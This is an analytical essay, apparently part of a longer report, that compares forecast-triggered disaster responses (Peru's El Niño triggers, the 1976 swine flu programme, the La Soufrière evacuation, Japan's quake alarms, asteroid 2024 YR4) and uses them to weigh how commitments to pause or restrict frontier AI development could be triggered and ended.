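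El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought disastrous floods to northern Peru in 1983 and 1998. In 2015 forecasters feared another strong one, but it did not arrive in Peru on schedule. German Red Cross' *El Niño in Peru* (2016) sets out a ladder of triggers drawn from several forecasts. The table uses one of those forecasts, the Peruvian government's estimate of the chance of an "extraordinary" El Niño.

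| Level | Trigger | Examples of what it released |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Awareness campaigns and local warning teams |
| Medium | 15% | First-aid equipment, drinking water for 2,000 families, stronger houses for 300 |
| High | 20% | Temporary housing for 100 families, help with storing seed |

*Implementing Forecast based Financing Mechanism in Peru* (2015) explains that more expensive actions need a higher probability, to limit the risk of acting in vain. The trigger for evacuation, a week ahead, was a 68 percent chance of a one-in-ten-year flood or a forecast of 30 millimetres of rain a day. The corresponding figures for handing out buckets and chlorine were 66 percent and 20 millimetres. Flood forecasts are not precise enough for a two-point difference in probability to matter, so in practice the rain forecasts had to separate the two actions.

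The forecasts met the low trigger in November 2015 and the medium one in January 2016, but El Niño was not strong in Peru. The German Red Cross admits that some actions were in vain and says most were useful in the long run. It has an interest in saying so, though later events partly supported the claim. A severe coastal El Niño struck in early 2017. Chlorine tablets from 2016 would have been no help by then, but among 113 houses in the district of Picsi, those whose roofs the Red Cross had strengthened had damage scores about 63 percent lower than similar houses without strengthened roofs.

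In another guide, the German Red Cross promises that disaster managers will not be blamed for acting when the procedure requires it, even if the disaster does not happen. Without that promise, a manager might wait until the disaster was certain.

False alarms remain common. The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) by the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, looked at a simplified version of these plans. By June 2025 national societies had activated five, and the hazard had arrived in three: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, a heatwave in Greece and floods in Nigeria. In two of those three, the activation came much later than planned. The five plans had a combined budget of nearly 1.1 million Swiss francs, so even a completely wasted activation would have cost about 220,000 francs on average. The IFRC also worries about keeping communities' trust after a false activation.

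### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on that concern because Americans receive many of them and about three quarters have been false alarms in some periods. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the recent rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. They controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms may still differ in ways they could not measure.

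*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey in the south-eastern United States, however, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter or other protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. But the survey relied on residents' own reports of what they did, which may have been inaccurate, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries.

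The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory in 2015. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Salting cost money, and leaving icy roads untreated brought a large penalty. Participants made worse decisions when the advice had a very high or very low rate of false alarms, but slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change how often they followed it. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions. No one's life depended on the outcome, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use advice than of how they behave in a tornado.

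Frequent false alarms probably do some harm, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Reducing them can also mean missing more real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, which led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. The newspaper quotes one forecaster as saying that their skill had not changed.

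Even a brief response to warnings adds up across a whole country. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion. That was less than an hour a year per person.

### Which conditions hold for transformative AI

Triggers for acting on flood forecasts work because agencies have many past floods to learn from, forecast only days ahead, take inexpensive actions and soon find out whether they were right. With transformative AI, the actions may be inexpensive, but the other three conditions don't hold.

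The shortage of past events is the hardest problem to fix. The Red Cross pilot had two false alarms in five activations, which is consistent with a long-run false alarm rate anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. A year with 146 independent activations would narrow that range to about eight percentage points either side of the estimate. Transformative AI has no past arrivals to count, but smaller AI events recur, such as a new model approaching a dangerous level of skill at hacking. A company could count how often its precautions for these events turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026 could start such a record if OpenAI published what it later learned about each danger. The record would help the company set triggers for safety tests, but not triggers tied to the arrival of transformative AI.

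Flood forecasts have short horizons partly because much of the water is already in the river upstream. AI is roughly similar, since a capability usually exists inside a company before it spreads through the economy. A government worried about mass unemployment could gain months of warning by watching what the leading companies' internal systems can do. That would not help against a system that was dangerous as soon as it existed. A forecast with a short horizon can also fail if the process is poorly understood, as the AI Futures Project's August forecast did within three months.

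The lesson about cheap actions carries over best. A series of thresholds like Peru's could tie better computer security to a 10 percent forecast, trained inspectors and tested shutdown procedures to a higher one, and a temporary pause to one higher still. The early actions should remain useful if the forecast is wrong, like the roofs in Picsi, and last long enough to allow for an error of several years in the date. A one-year pause that begins three years too early will end before the danger arrives, while a secure data centre may still be secure. The Red Cross offers no precedent for deleting a model or bombing a data centre. In Uganda, it would not evacuate a village on forecasts it was prepared to use for chlorine tablets.

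People who act on forecasts of transformative AI also mostly cannot find out quickly whether they needed to. The Uganda Red Cross knows within 30 days whether its chlorine tablets were needed, but someone who acts in 2026 on a forecast for 2035 may wait nine years. Digging a trench does not affect whether the river rises, so a false flood alarm is easy to recognise, but a pause in AI development could prevent what was forecast and so make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

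## Single emergency decisions taken on a forecast

Flood agencies act on forecasts often enough to learn from their mistakes. Governments sometimes have to act on forecasts of much rarer events, with few similar decisions to learn from, as they would with transformative AI. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a pandemic that never came. The same year, French authorities moved about 70,000 people away from a volcano, but the eruption they feared did not happen.

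### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza. Some had a new strain resembling the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study requested by the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) counted one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits. Searches elsewhere in the United States and abroad found no other outbreak.

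On 10 March the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most of those present later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote of a "strong possibility". Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", though no new evidence explains the change from possibility to certainty.

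No probability threshold guided the decision. When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that this was enough for action. He thought no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent.

President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone in the country. Injections began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme. The pandemic had not come, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases that began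 between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all, and about 30 people died.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining several decisions in one. Only making the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. But Sencer's memo presented a single choice, "go or no go", with a deadline two weeks away.

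The planners also hadn't decided in advance what would change the plan. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that Alexander got no answer. By the summer there had been no second outbreak, but Ford's advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so he had no reason to reconsider.

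With a number, he might have had one. Suppose the chance was 10 percent in March, and a virus able to cause a pandemic would have caused a second outbreak by October three times out of four. Without a second outbreak, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7 percent

Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the December review may count, but argue that the earlier ones had no written assumptions to test.

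The case for the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme is stronger than its reputation suggests. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. The vaccine took two weeks to bring immunity, while the virus could make people ill within days and spread by air travel. Sencer was defending his own decision, which was part of the reason he lost his job, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, supports part of his argument. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, largely because most countries could not make enough vaccine. Dehner argues that if a pandemic had come, this policy would have repeated the failures of 1957 and 1968, when vaccines arrived too late.

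The choice between vaccinating at once and stockpiling the vaccine depends on how many people would die because of the delay. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans and immediate vaccination of everyone would prevent half of those deaths. At the rate seen in 1976, side effects would kill about 150 people. Even a 2 percent chance of a pandemic makes immediate vaccination better than doing nothing, since it would prevent 500 pandemic deaths on average. The table compares immediate vaccination with a stockpile that the government would use only after a second outbreak, assuming that such an outbreak always means a pandemic.

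| Share of the benefit that survives the delay | Chance of a pandemic above which immediate vaccination saves more lives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 10.7% |

Most of these figures fall within the experts' range of 2 to 20 percent, so a better probability estimate alone would not have settled the decision. Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak, but Sencer's staff thought even a short delay could be too long. Nobody in March knew about the link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, so planners would have had to guess how much unknown harm to allow for.

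In *Swine flu of 1976*, a 2009 interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Fineberg still defended preparing for unlikely disasters. He said that someone who tells you not to insure your house this year will probably turn out to be right, but that taking the advice would be foolhardy.

### The evacuation around La Soufrière

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. The explosion threw out only old rock and ash, but scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was also rising, which could have led to a far more violent eruption. One report wrongly described fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. According to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe,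 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), that report contributed to the decision to evacuate.

The authorities had no agreed probability and no threshold. The French president had visited in May and asked for a "zero risk" policy, which was impossible near an active volcano. People also remembered the 1902 eruption of Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which killed nearly 30,000 people.

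On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuation lasted four to six months. The volcano exploded 26 times, but magma never reached the surface and nobody died. Komorowski and colleagues put the cost at 60 percent of annual GDP per person, excluding uninsured belongings and livestock. The evacuation also damaged the economy of Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, and left many residents distrustful of scientists.

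Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, later estimated how likely an eruption had been. They built a model that links hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to observable signs, such as earthquakes and gas. Experts supplied the probabilities for each link. For 31 August 1976, the model gives a 50 percent chance of no eruption and about a 40 percent chance of a magmatic eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that a formal analysis could have supported the evacuation. However, the experts already knew how the crisis had ended, which may have affected their answers.

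Unlike an injection, an evacuation can be ended at any time, but the authorities had set no condition for ending this one. In November an international committee of scientists judged the danger low enough for people to start going home. The explosions resumed in January, and some were among the largest of the crisis.

Volcanologists have since worked out when an evacuation is worthwhile. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, and Marzocchi and Woo (2009) compare its cost with the deaths it might prevent, as in the cost-loss rule. Suppose moving one person away for 20 weeks costs $20,000, the government values saving a life at $5 million, and a fifth of those who stayed would die if the eruption reached them. The threshold is then

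20,000 / (0.2 × 5,000,000) = 2 percent

*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses an even lower threshold, 0.826 percent, in a scenario for Auckland, New Zealand. That threshold applies to the chance of the hazard reaching a particular place, whereas the 40 percent for La Soufrière is the chance of an eruption anywhere on the volcano. Even if only one such eruption in ten had reached the evacuated towns, the chance of the towns being hit would have been 4 percent, well above both thresholds.

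Officials could repeat the same calculation every Monday to decide when to let people return. At $1,000 a week, keeping them away for one more week is worthwhile if the chance of a deadly eruption that week is above 0.1 percent.

At thresholds this low, most evacuations could turn out unnecessary, and people might eventually refuse to leave. Agreeing on the rule beforehand could help. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, which applies the method to Vesuvius, recommends quantitative, transparent rules that others can test.

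### Japan's earthquake alarm

In the mid-1970s Japanese seismologists warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could soon strike the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo. They based the warning partly on the intervals between past earthquakes. A 1978 law created an alarm system. The Japan Meteorological Agency used strainmeters, which detect tiny changes in the shape of rock, to look for "pre-slip", a slow fault movement that scientists hoped would come before the earthquake. If the agency found it, the prime minister would announce that the earthquake would hit within three days, according to a presentation by the seismologist Robert Geller, a critic of the system. *Changing Disaster Measures in Great Earthquake* (2017) explains that the announcement could lead to evacuations and a halt to public transport.

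This trigger did not involve a probability. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) calls the approach "deterministic", since the government would have announced that an earthquake was coming, not that one had become more likely.

No prime minister ever issued the warning, and the Tokai earthquake did not happen. Officials did not predict the disastrous earthquakes that struck Kobe in 1995 and north-eastern Japan in 2011. The Japan Times' *Don't rely on quake predictions* (2016) argued that the law had no scientific basis. *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake* (Kamaya, 2019) reports that in August 2017 a government committee concluded it was difficult to predict an earthquake's time, place and size "with high certainty". The government abandoned the Tokai predictions that year.

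For almost four decades, Japan had a plan for a drastic shutdown that depended on a signal nobody had shown to be reliable. The lack of a signal from the strainmeters could not show whether the method worked, because a working method would also have given no signal if no earthquake was due. The other half of the law was more useful because it subsidised urgent safety works, which will help whether or not anybody predicts the earthquake. Government Technology describes Shizuoka, the prefecture at the centre of the forecast, as working to become the most "quake-ready" in Japan.

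The newer system covers the whole Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone that runs south-west from Tokai, and makes weaker claims. It is based on the fact that one large earthquake there can follow another. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Be ready for huge earthquakes at intervals over time* cites two pairs, one about 32 hours apart in 1854 and one two years apart that began in 1944. When the risk is higher than usual, the government asks people to check their emergency supplies and escape routes. After the most serious signs, it also asks people who could not escape a tsunami in time to evacuate for a week.

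Japan's government issued its first advisory about a possible much larger earthquake on 8 August 2024, hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki in the south-west. Officials put the chance of the larger earthquake within a week at about one in several hundred. The usual estimate at the time was a 70 to 80 percent chance within 30 years, or about 1 in 1,100 for an average week. The risk had risen several times over but was still below 1 percent. Some seaside towns closed their beaches and hotels lost bookings, but there was no general shutdown. The larger earthquake did not come, and the government lifted the advisory after a week.

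An advisory could drag on if no official wanted to be the one to cancel it, and the fixed period prevents this. The length is a compromise, since a one-week advisory would have covered the second earthquake in 1854 but not the one in 1946.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, already had a rule to send out a formal notification when the chance of an impact passed a threshold of 1 percent.

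Asteroid 2024 YR4's estimated chance of hitting Earth crossed the 1 percent notification threshold in January 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified US government agencies, the United Nations and a group that plans space missions, and astronomers used more telescopes to track the asteroid. IAWN said the chance might rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1 percent. It peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* gives 1.5 percent for the next day and 0.28 percent for the day after. By 23 February the chance had fallen to 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN (2025), which then issued an all-clear.

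While the estimate was still climbing, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called the rise "an expected result". This is consistent with the rule that a sound forecaster cannot expect her forecast to rise on average, because the probability usually rises by a little and occasionally falls by a lot.

Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line a million kilometres long. Earth lies somewhere on the line and is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of an impact is 1.3 percent. Each new set of observations rules out a tenth of the line. Nine times out of ten, the first set rules out a part that doesn't include Earth. Earth then takes up more of what is left, and the chance of an impact rises to 1.44 percent. One time in ten, the first set rules out the part that includes Earth, and the chance drops to zero. The average is 0.9 × 1.44, which is still 1.3 percent.

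After ten rounds without a drop, the chance of impact is 3.7 percent. About a third of asteroids that start at 1.3 percent will get that far, and nearly all of them will miss. Real orbit estimates are more complicated because some positions are more likely than others. Scientific American reported that the estimate for 2024 YR4 also fluctuated near its peak, partly because a full moon interfered with observations. But someone who had watched the estimate rise for three weeks had no reason to expect it to keep rising.

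Nearly all such notifications will be false alarms, but each requires little more than messages and telescope time, and it lapses when the chance of impact falls. More expensive steps have higher thresholds, as in Peru's plan for El Niño. International guidelines recommend that countries begin preparing on the ground once the chance of impact passes 10 percent and the impact would be less than 20 years away.

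### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England tied a promise to a measured figure instead of a probability. It wanted to reassure households and businesses that it would not raise interest rates as soon as the economy began to recover, so it promised not to consider raising its main rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 percent to 7 percent. It expected this to take about three years.

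Anyone could check the unemployment rate, so only the date was a forecast. But the promise also had escape clauses, one of which depended on a probability. The promise would lapse if the Bank's own forecast was that inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months.

Unemployment averaged 6.9 percent in the three months to February 2014, more than two years earlier than the Bank had forecast. The Bank had expected companies to get more output from their existing workers, but productivity hardly grew and companies hired more people instead. Unemployment therefore fell to 7 percent without the pressure on wages and prices that would have justified higher interest rates.

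The Bank could reconsider easily because it had said it would review rates at 7 percent, not raise them automatically. In February 2014, shortly before unemployment fell to that level, it replaced the rule with broader guidance based on how much spare capacity the economy had. It did not raise rates until November 2017. An automatic trigger would have forced it to raise them more than three years earlier. People who had borrowed in 2013 because they expected low rates until 2016 got those rates, even though the forecast behind the Bank's promise was wrong.

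A capability threshold for AI could fail in the same way, since a model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous.

### What made some false alarms expensive

The feared pandemic, eruption, earthquake and asteroid impact all failed to arrive, but this does not prove that the forecasts were too high. Take 10 percent for the pandemic, 40 percent for the eruption, half a percent for the earthquake and 3.1 percent for the asteroid. If all four figures were correct and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was

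0.9 × 0.6 × 0.995 × 0.969 = 52 percent

The harm from a false alarm depended mostly on what people did and how easily they could stop. The swine flu programme and the evacuation of Guadeloupe did the most damage, and in both cases the authorities started a very large action without agreeing on what would end it. Japan's 2024 advisory had an end date, and the asteroid notification depended on a number that astronomers updated every day. Even the swine flu programme could have stopped with the vaccine in storage, when a mistake would have cost only money. A preventive strike has no such stopping point because the damage comes all at once.

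These cases are a selected sample. Expensive false alarms lead to inquiries and books, while a government that considers an evacuation and rightly decides against it attracts little attention. Forecasts that saved lives are also easy to leave out. In 1991 scientists forecast the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, and evacuations saved at least 5,000 people. Waiting has also led to many deaths. In 1985 scientists had mapped the danger from Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, but the authorities did not evacuate the town of Armero in time, and mudflows from the eruption killed more than 20,000 people.

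## Ways of writing a trigger and what each one costs

People who write a commitment about AI can decide in advance what will start and end the promised action, which the authorities in both 1976 emergencies failed to do. But a clause that prevents false alarms often makes misses more likely, and vice versa.

### Whether crossing a threshold settles the matter

A threshold dictates a decision if crossing it obliges somebody to take a fixed action, and informs the decision if crossing it only obliges them to reconsider. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds only to inform decisions about releasing models and setting capability thresholds, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company that crosses a risk threshold might have to run deeper tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto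 the release.

Two years later the estimates were still weak. The EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports no consensus on what that is. The methods used for nuclear reactors assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers mostly still define acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

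If a threshold only informs decisions, a company can note that it has been reached and carry on. A risk estimate that feeds into OpenAI's process for choosing safeguards, for example, doesn't bind anybody. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

Many industries use two risk thresholds, and operators whose risk falls between them typically have to reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI commitment could likewise require a review at a low probability and a fixed action at a high one.

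Extinction is hard to fit into any rule that multiplies probability by severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. Any limit on the product would then forbid every release. Setting a separate probability limit for each size of disaster avoids this problem, but somebody still has to choose the limits, and existing ones for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

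A company can also get around a limit by splitting the risk into separate scenarios. Ten scenarios with a 0.9 percent chance each would all fall below a 1 percent limit, though together they could add up to nearly 9 percent. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with one limit for all three.

### Agreement between forecasters

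Requiring two forecasters to agree reduces false alarms but delays correct ones. The table assumes a threshold of 50 percent and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Rule | Chance of crossing if the truth is 30% | Chance of crossing if the truth is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast is above 50% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Both of two forecasts are above 50% | 0.05% | 71% |
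| The average of two forecasts is above 50% | 0.23% | 92% |
| At least two of three forecasts are above 50% | 0.15% | 93% |

Averaging two forecasts, or requiring two out of three to cross the threshold, reduces both false alarms and misses. Requiring every forecast to cross it makes sense only if a false alarm would be far worse than a miss.

These gains shrink if the forecasters share information. Suppose half the variance in each forecaster's errors comes from a source they share, such as the same misleading benchmark. The chance that both forecasts wrongly cross 50 percent is then about 0.4 percent, eight times as high as with independent errors. If they share all their errors, requiring a second forecast doesn't lower the chance of a false trigger at all.

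Forecasters may also disagree for lasting reasons rather than because of random errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI decades later than Lifland's group does, so if a rule required both to agree, the panel's forecast would in practice determine when the trigger fired.

Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the probability of each step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the weapon and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the overall estimate. But small biases multiply, so if five assessors each shade their estimate down by a tenth, the combined probability is 41 percent too low.

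### Graded steps

A commitment can put reversible steps first. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capability, it paused only those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests confirmed the capability 25 days after the first warning. Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections. The pause was reversible because each activity could resume once it met the requirements, but OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

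Early steps also raise the threshold for the irreversible one. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, and a company has three options:

- better security, which costs 1 and averts 10 of the loss
- better security and a pause, which together cost 10 and avert 50
- a permanent halt, which costs 45 and averts 90

If the company could only halt permanently or do nothing, it should halt when the probability passes 45/90, or 50 percent. With all three options, it should improve security at 10 percent and pause at 9/40, or 22.5 percent. A permanent halt costs 35 more than a pause and averts only 40 more, so the threshold for halting rises to 35/40, or 87.5 percent.

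A series of steps gives a company more places to stop, but a sudden advance can pass several thresholds between two reviews. Early warnings help with this problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework includes tests with "alert thresholds" meant to give notice before a model reaches a dangerous level.

### Standing down and waiting

If a pause starts when the forecast rises above 50 percent and ends when it falls below 50, ordinary news will start and stop it repeatedly. Setting a lower level for ending the pause makes this less frequent. If that level is 40 percent, a sound fixed-date forecast that has reached 50 and moves in small steps has, as noted earlier, a 5/6 chance of falling to 40. It then has a 4/5 chance of climbing back to 50 before it reaches zero. The chance that one pause leads to another is therefore 5/6 × 4/5, or two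 thirds, and the average number of pauses, counting the first, is three. If the pause ends at level b, the average is (1 − b) / (1 − 2b).

| Stand-down level | Average number of pauses |
|---|---|
| 49% | 25.5 |
| 45% | 5.5 |
| 40% | 3 |
| 30% | 1.75 |

The further the threshold for resuming work is set below the threshold for pausing, the longer a company may stay paused at a probability that would not have justified pausing in the first place. The forecast may also fall because the pause is reducing the danger, which would return if work resumed. The forecast used to decide whether to resume should therefore estimate what would happen if work resumed. A threshold for resuming doesn't help with an action that nobody can undo.

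A waiting period keeps a single bad reading from setting off the trigger. In the earlier example of a forecaster with independent monthly errors, suppose the true value is 30 percent. Requiring two readings in a row above 50 percent then cuts the chance of a false alarm within 30 months from about half to 1.5 percent. If the true value is 60 percent, the trigger goes off after 2.6 months on average instead of 1.2. Real errors last longer than the example assumes, since a forecaster who relies on a faulty model in March will probably still rely on it in April.

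Whoever writes the trigger also has to decide what happens during the waiting period. Under a monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A slower rule could do the same by requiring an immediate pause, with the waiting period used to decide whether to do anything irreversible.

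### Expiry dates

OpenAI's clause still relied on a 2018 definition of AGI eight years later. An expiry date would have forced the company to reconsider the definition, but it would also have let the company escape its promise by waiting.

Whether a rule outlasts its expiry date depends on who wants it to continue. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government had wanted to keep those powers, but an AI company that has promised to pause would usually gain if the promise lapsed.

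A review date is safer if the old terms stay in force until the company replaces them and looser terms take effect only after a notice period. With 12 months' notice, the policy that Anthropic loosened in February 2026 would have remained in force until February 2027. But a company would also have to follow a bad rule for a year after discovering that it is bad.

### Who declares the trigger met

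Companies that judge their own triggers can reach opposite conclusions at about the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both may have been right, but outsiders had little way of checking.

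An outside body, like Chile's independent budget panels, has less reason to bias the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A body that could declare that a company must stop would have more power than these evaluators, and it would need a right to information that the company could not withdraw.

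Outside bodies are slower and may have their own stake in the outcome. Their independence alone also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide that, because the public bears the risk.

### A condition that others act too

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, AI developers increasingly agreed that progress might have to slow but that no company could reasonably slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international system for slowing development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories called for ways to verify a slowdown and for the same rules to apply to every company at the same time.

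A promise to stop if others stop protects a company from falling behind, but it also lets one holdout release all the others from it, as Anthropic's conditions about competitors do. Suppose five companies each have an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to pause. There is a 33 percent chance that all five are willing and a 74 percent chance that at least four are. A promise that takes effect once four have joined is much more likely to lead to a pause, but it lets one company continue development.

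*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This prevents a company from gaining an advantage when its model passes and a rival's fails, but it makes unnecessary pauses more likely. If each of five models has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing, the chance that everyone pauses unnecessarily is 23 percent. An agreement among competitors to pause could also break competition law.

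*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government-controlled project could set one standard for pausing without worrying about a race between companies. But a race between countries might continue, and an error by the project's leaders would affect all of its work.

Some promises depend less openly on what competitors do. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's threat scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival has released a similar model, Meta's no longer uniquely enables the scenario, so the promise no longer applies. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against what they expect competitors to do, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

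On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the first proposal as worded, because evolving limits can always move, but too harsh on the second, which would put the burden of proof on developers.

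### Adding an observed capability

A forecast trigger can go off without any dangerous AI system existing. Requiring an observed capability as well prevents that, provided that the capability is a good sign of danger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing such capabilities:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability could harm society.
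- Reducing the risk could require difficult measures. If cheap ones are enough, developers can simply take them as soon as the risk seems plausible.
- Without those measures, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

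The trigger "a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2035" does poorly on the first and fourth criteria because it doesn't identify how the harm would happen and no test of a model could show that it had been met. One of Karnofsky's examples, an AI that can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, does better on both.

Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons example, the test would be whether a model can guide an amateur through an equally difficult but safe task. A model that passed might be harmless in the real world, but developers would have no practical test left to show that. He thinks they should then arguably assume there is a strong possibility that it is dangerous.

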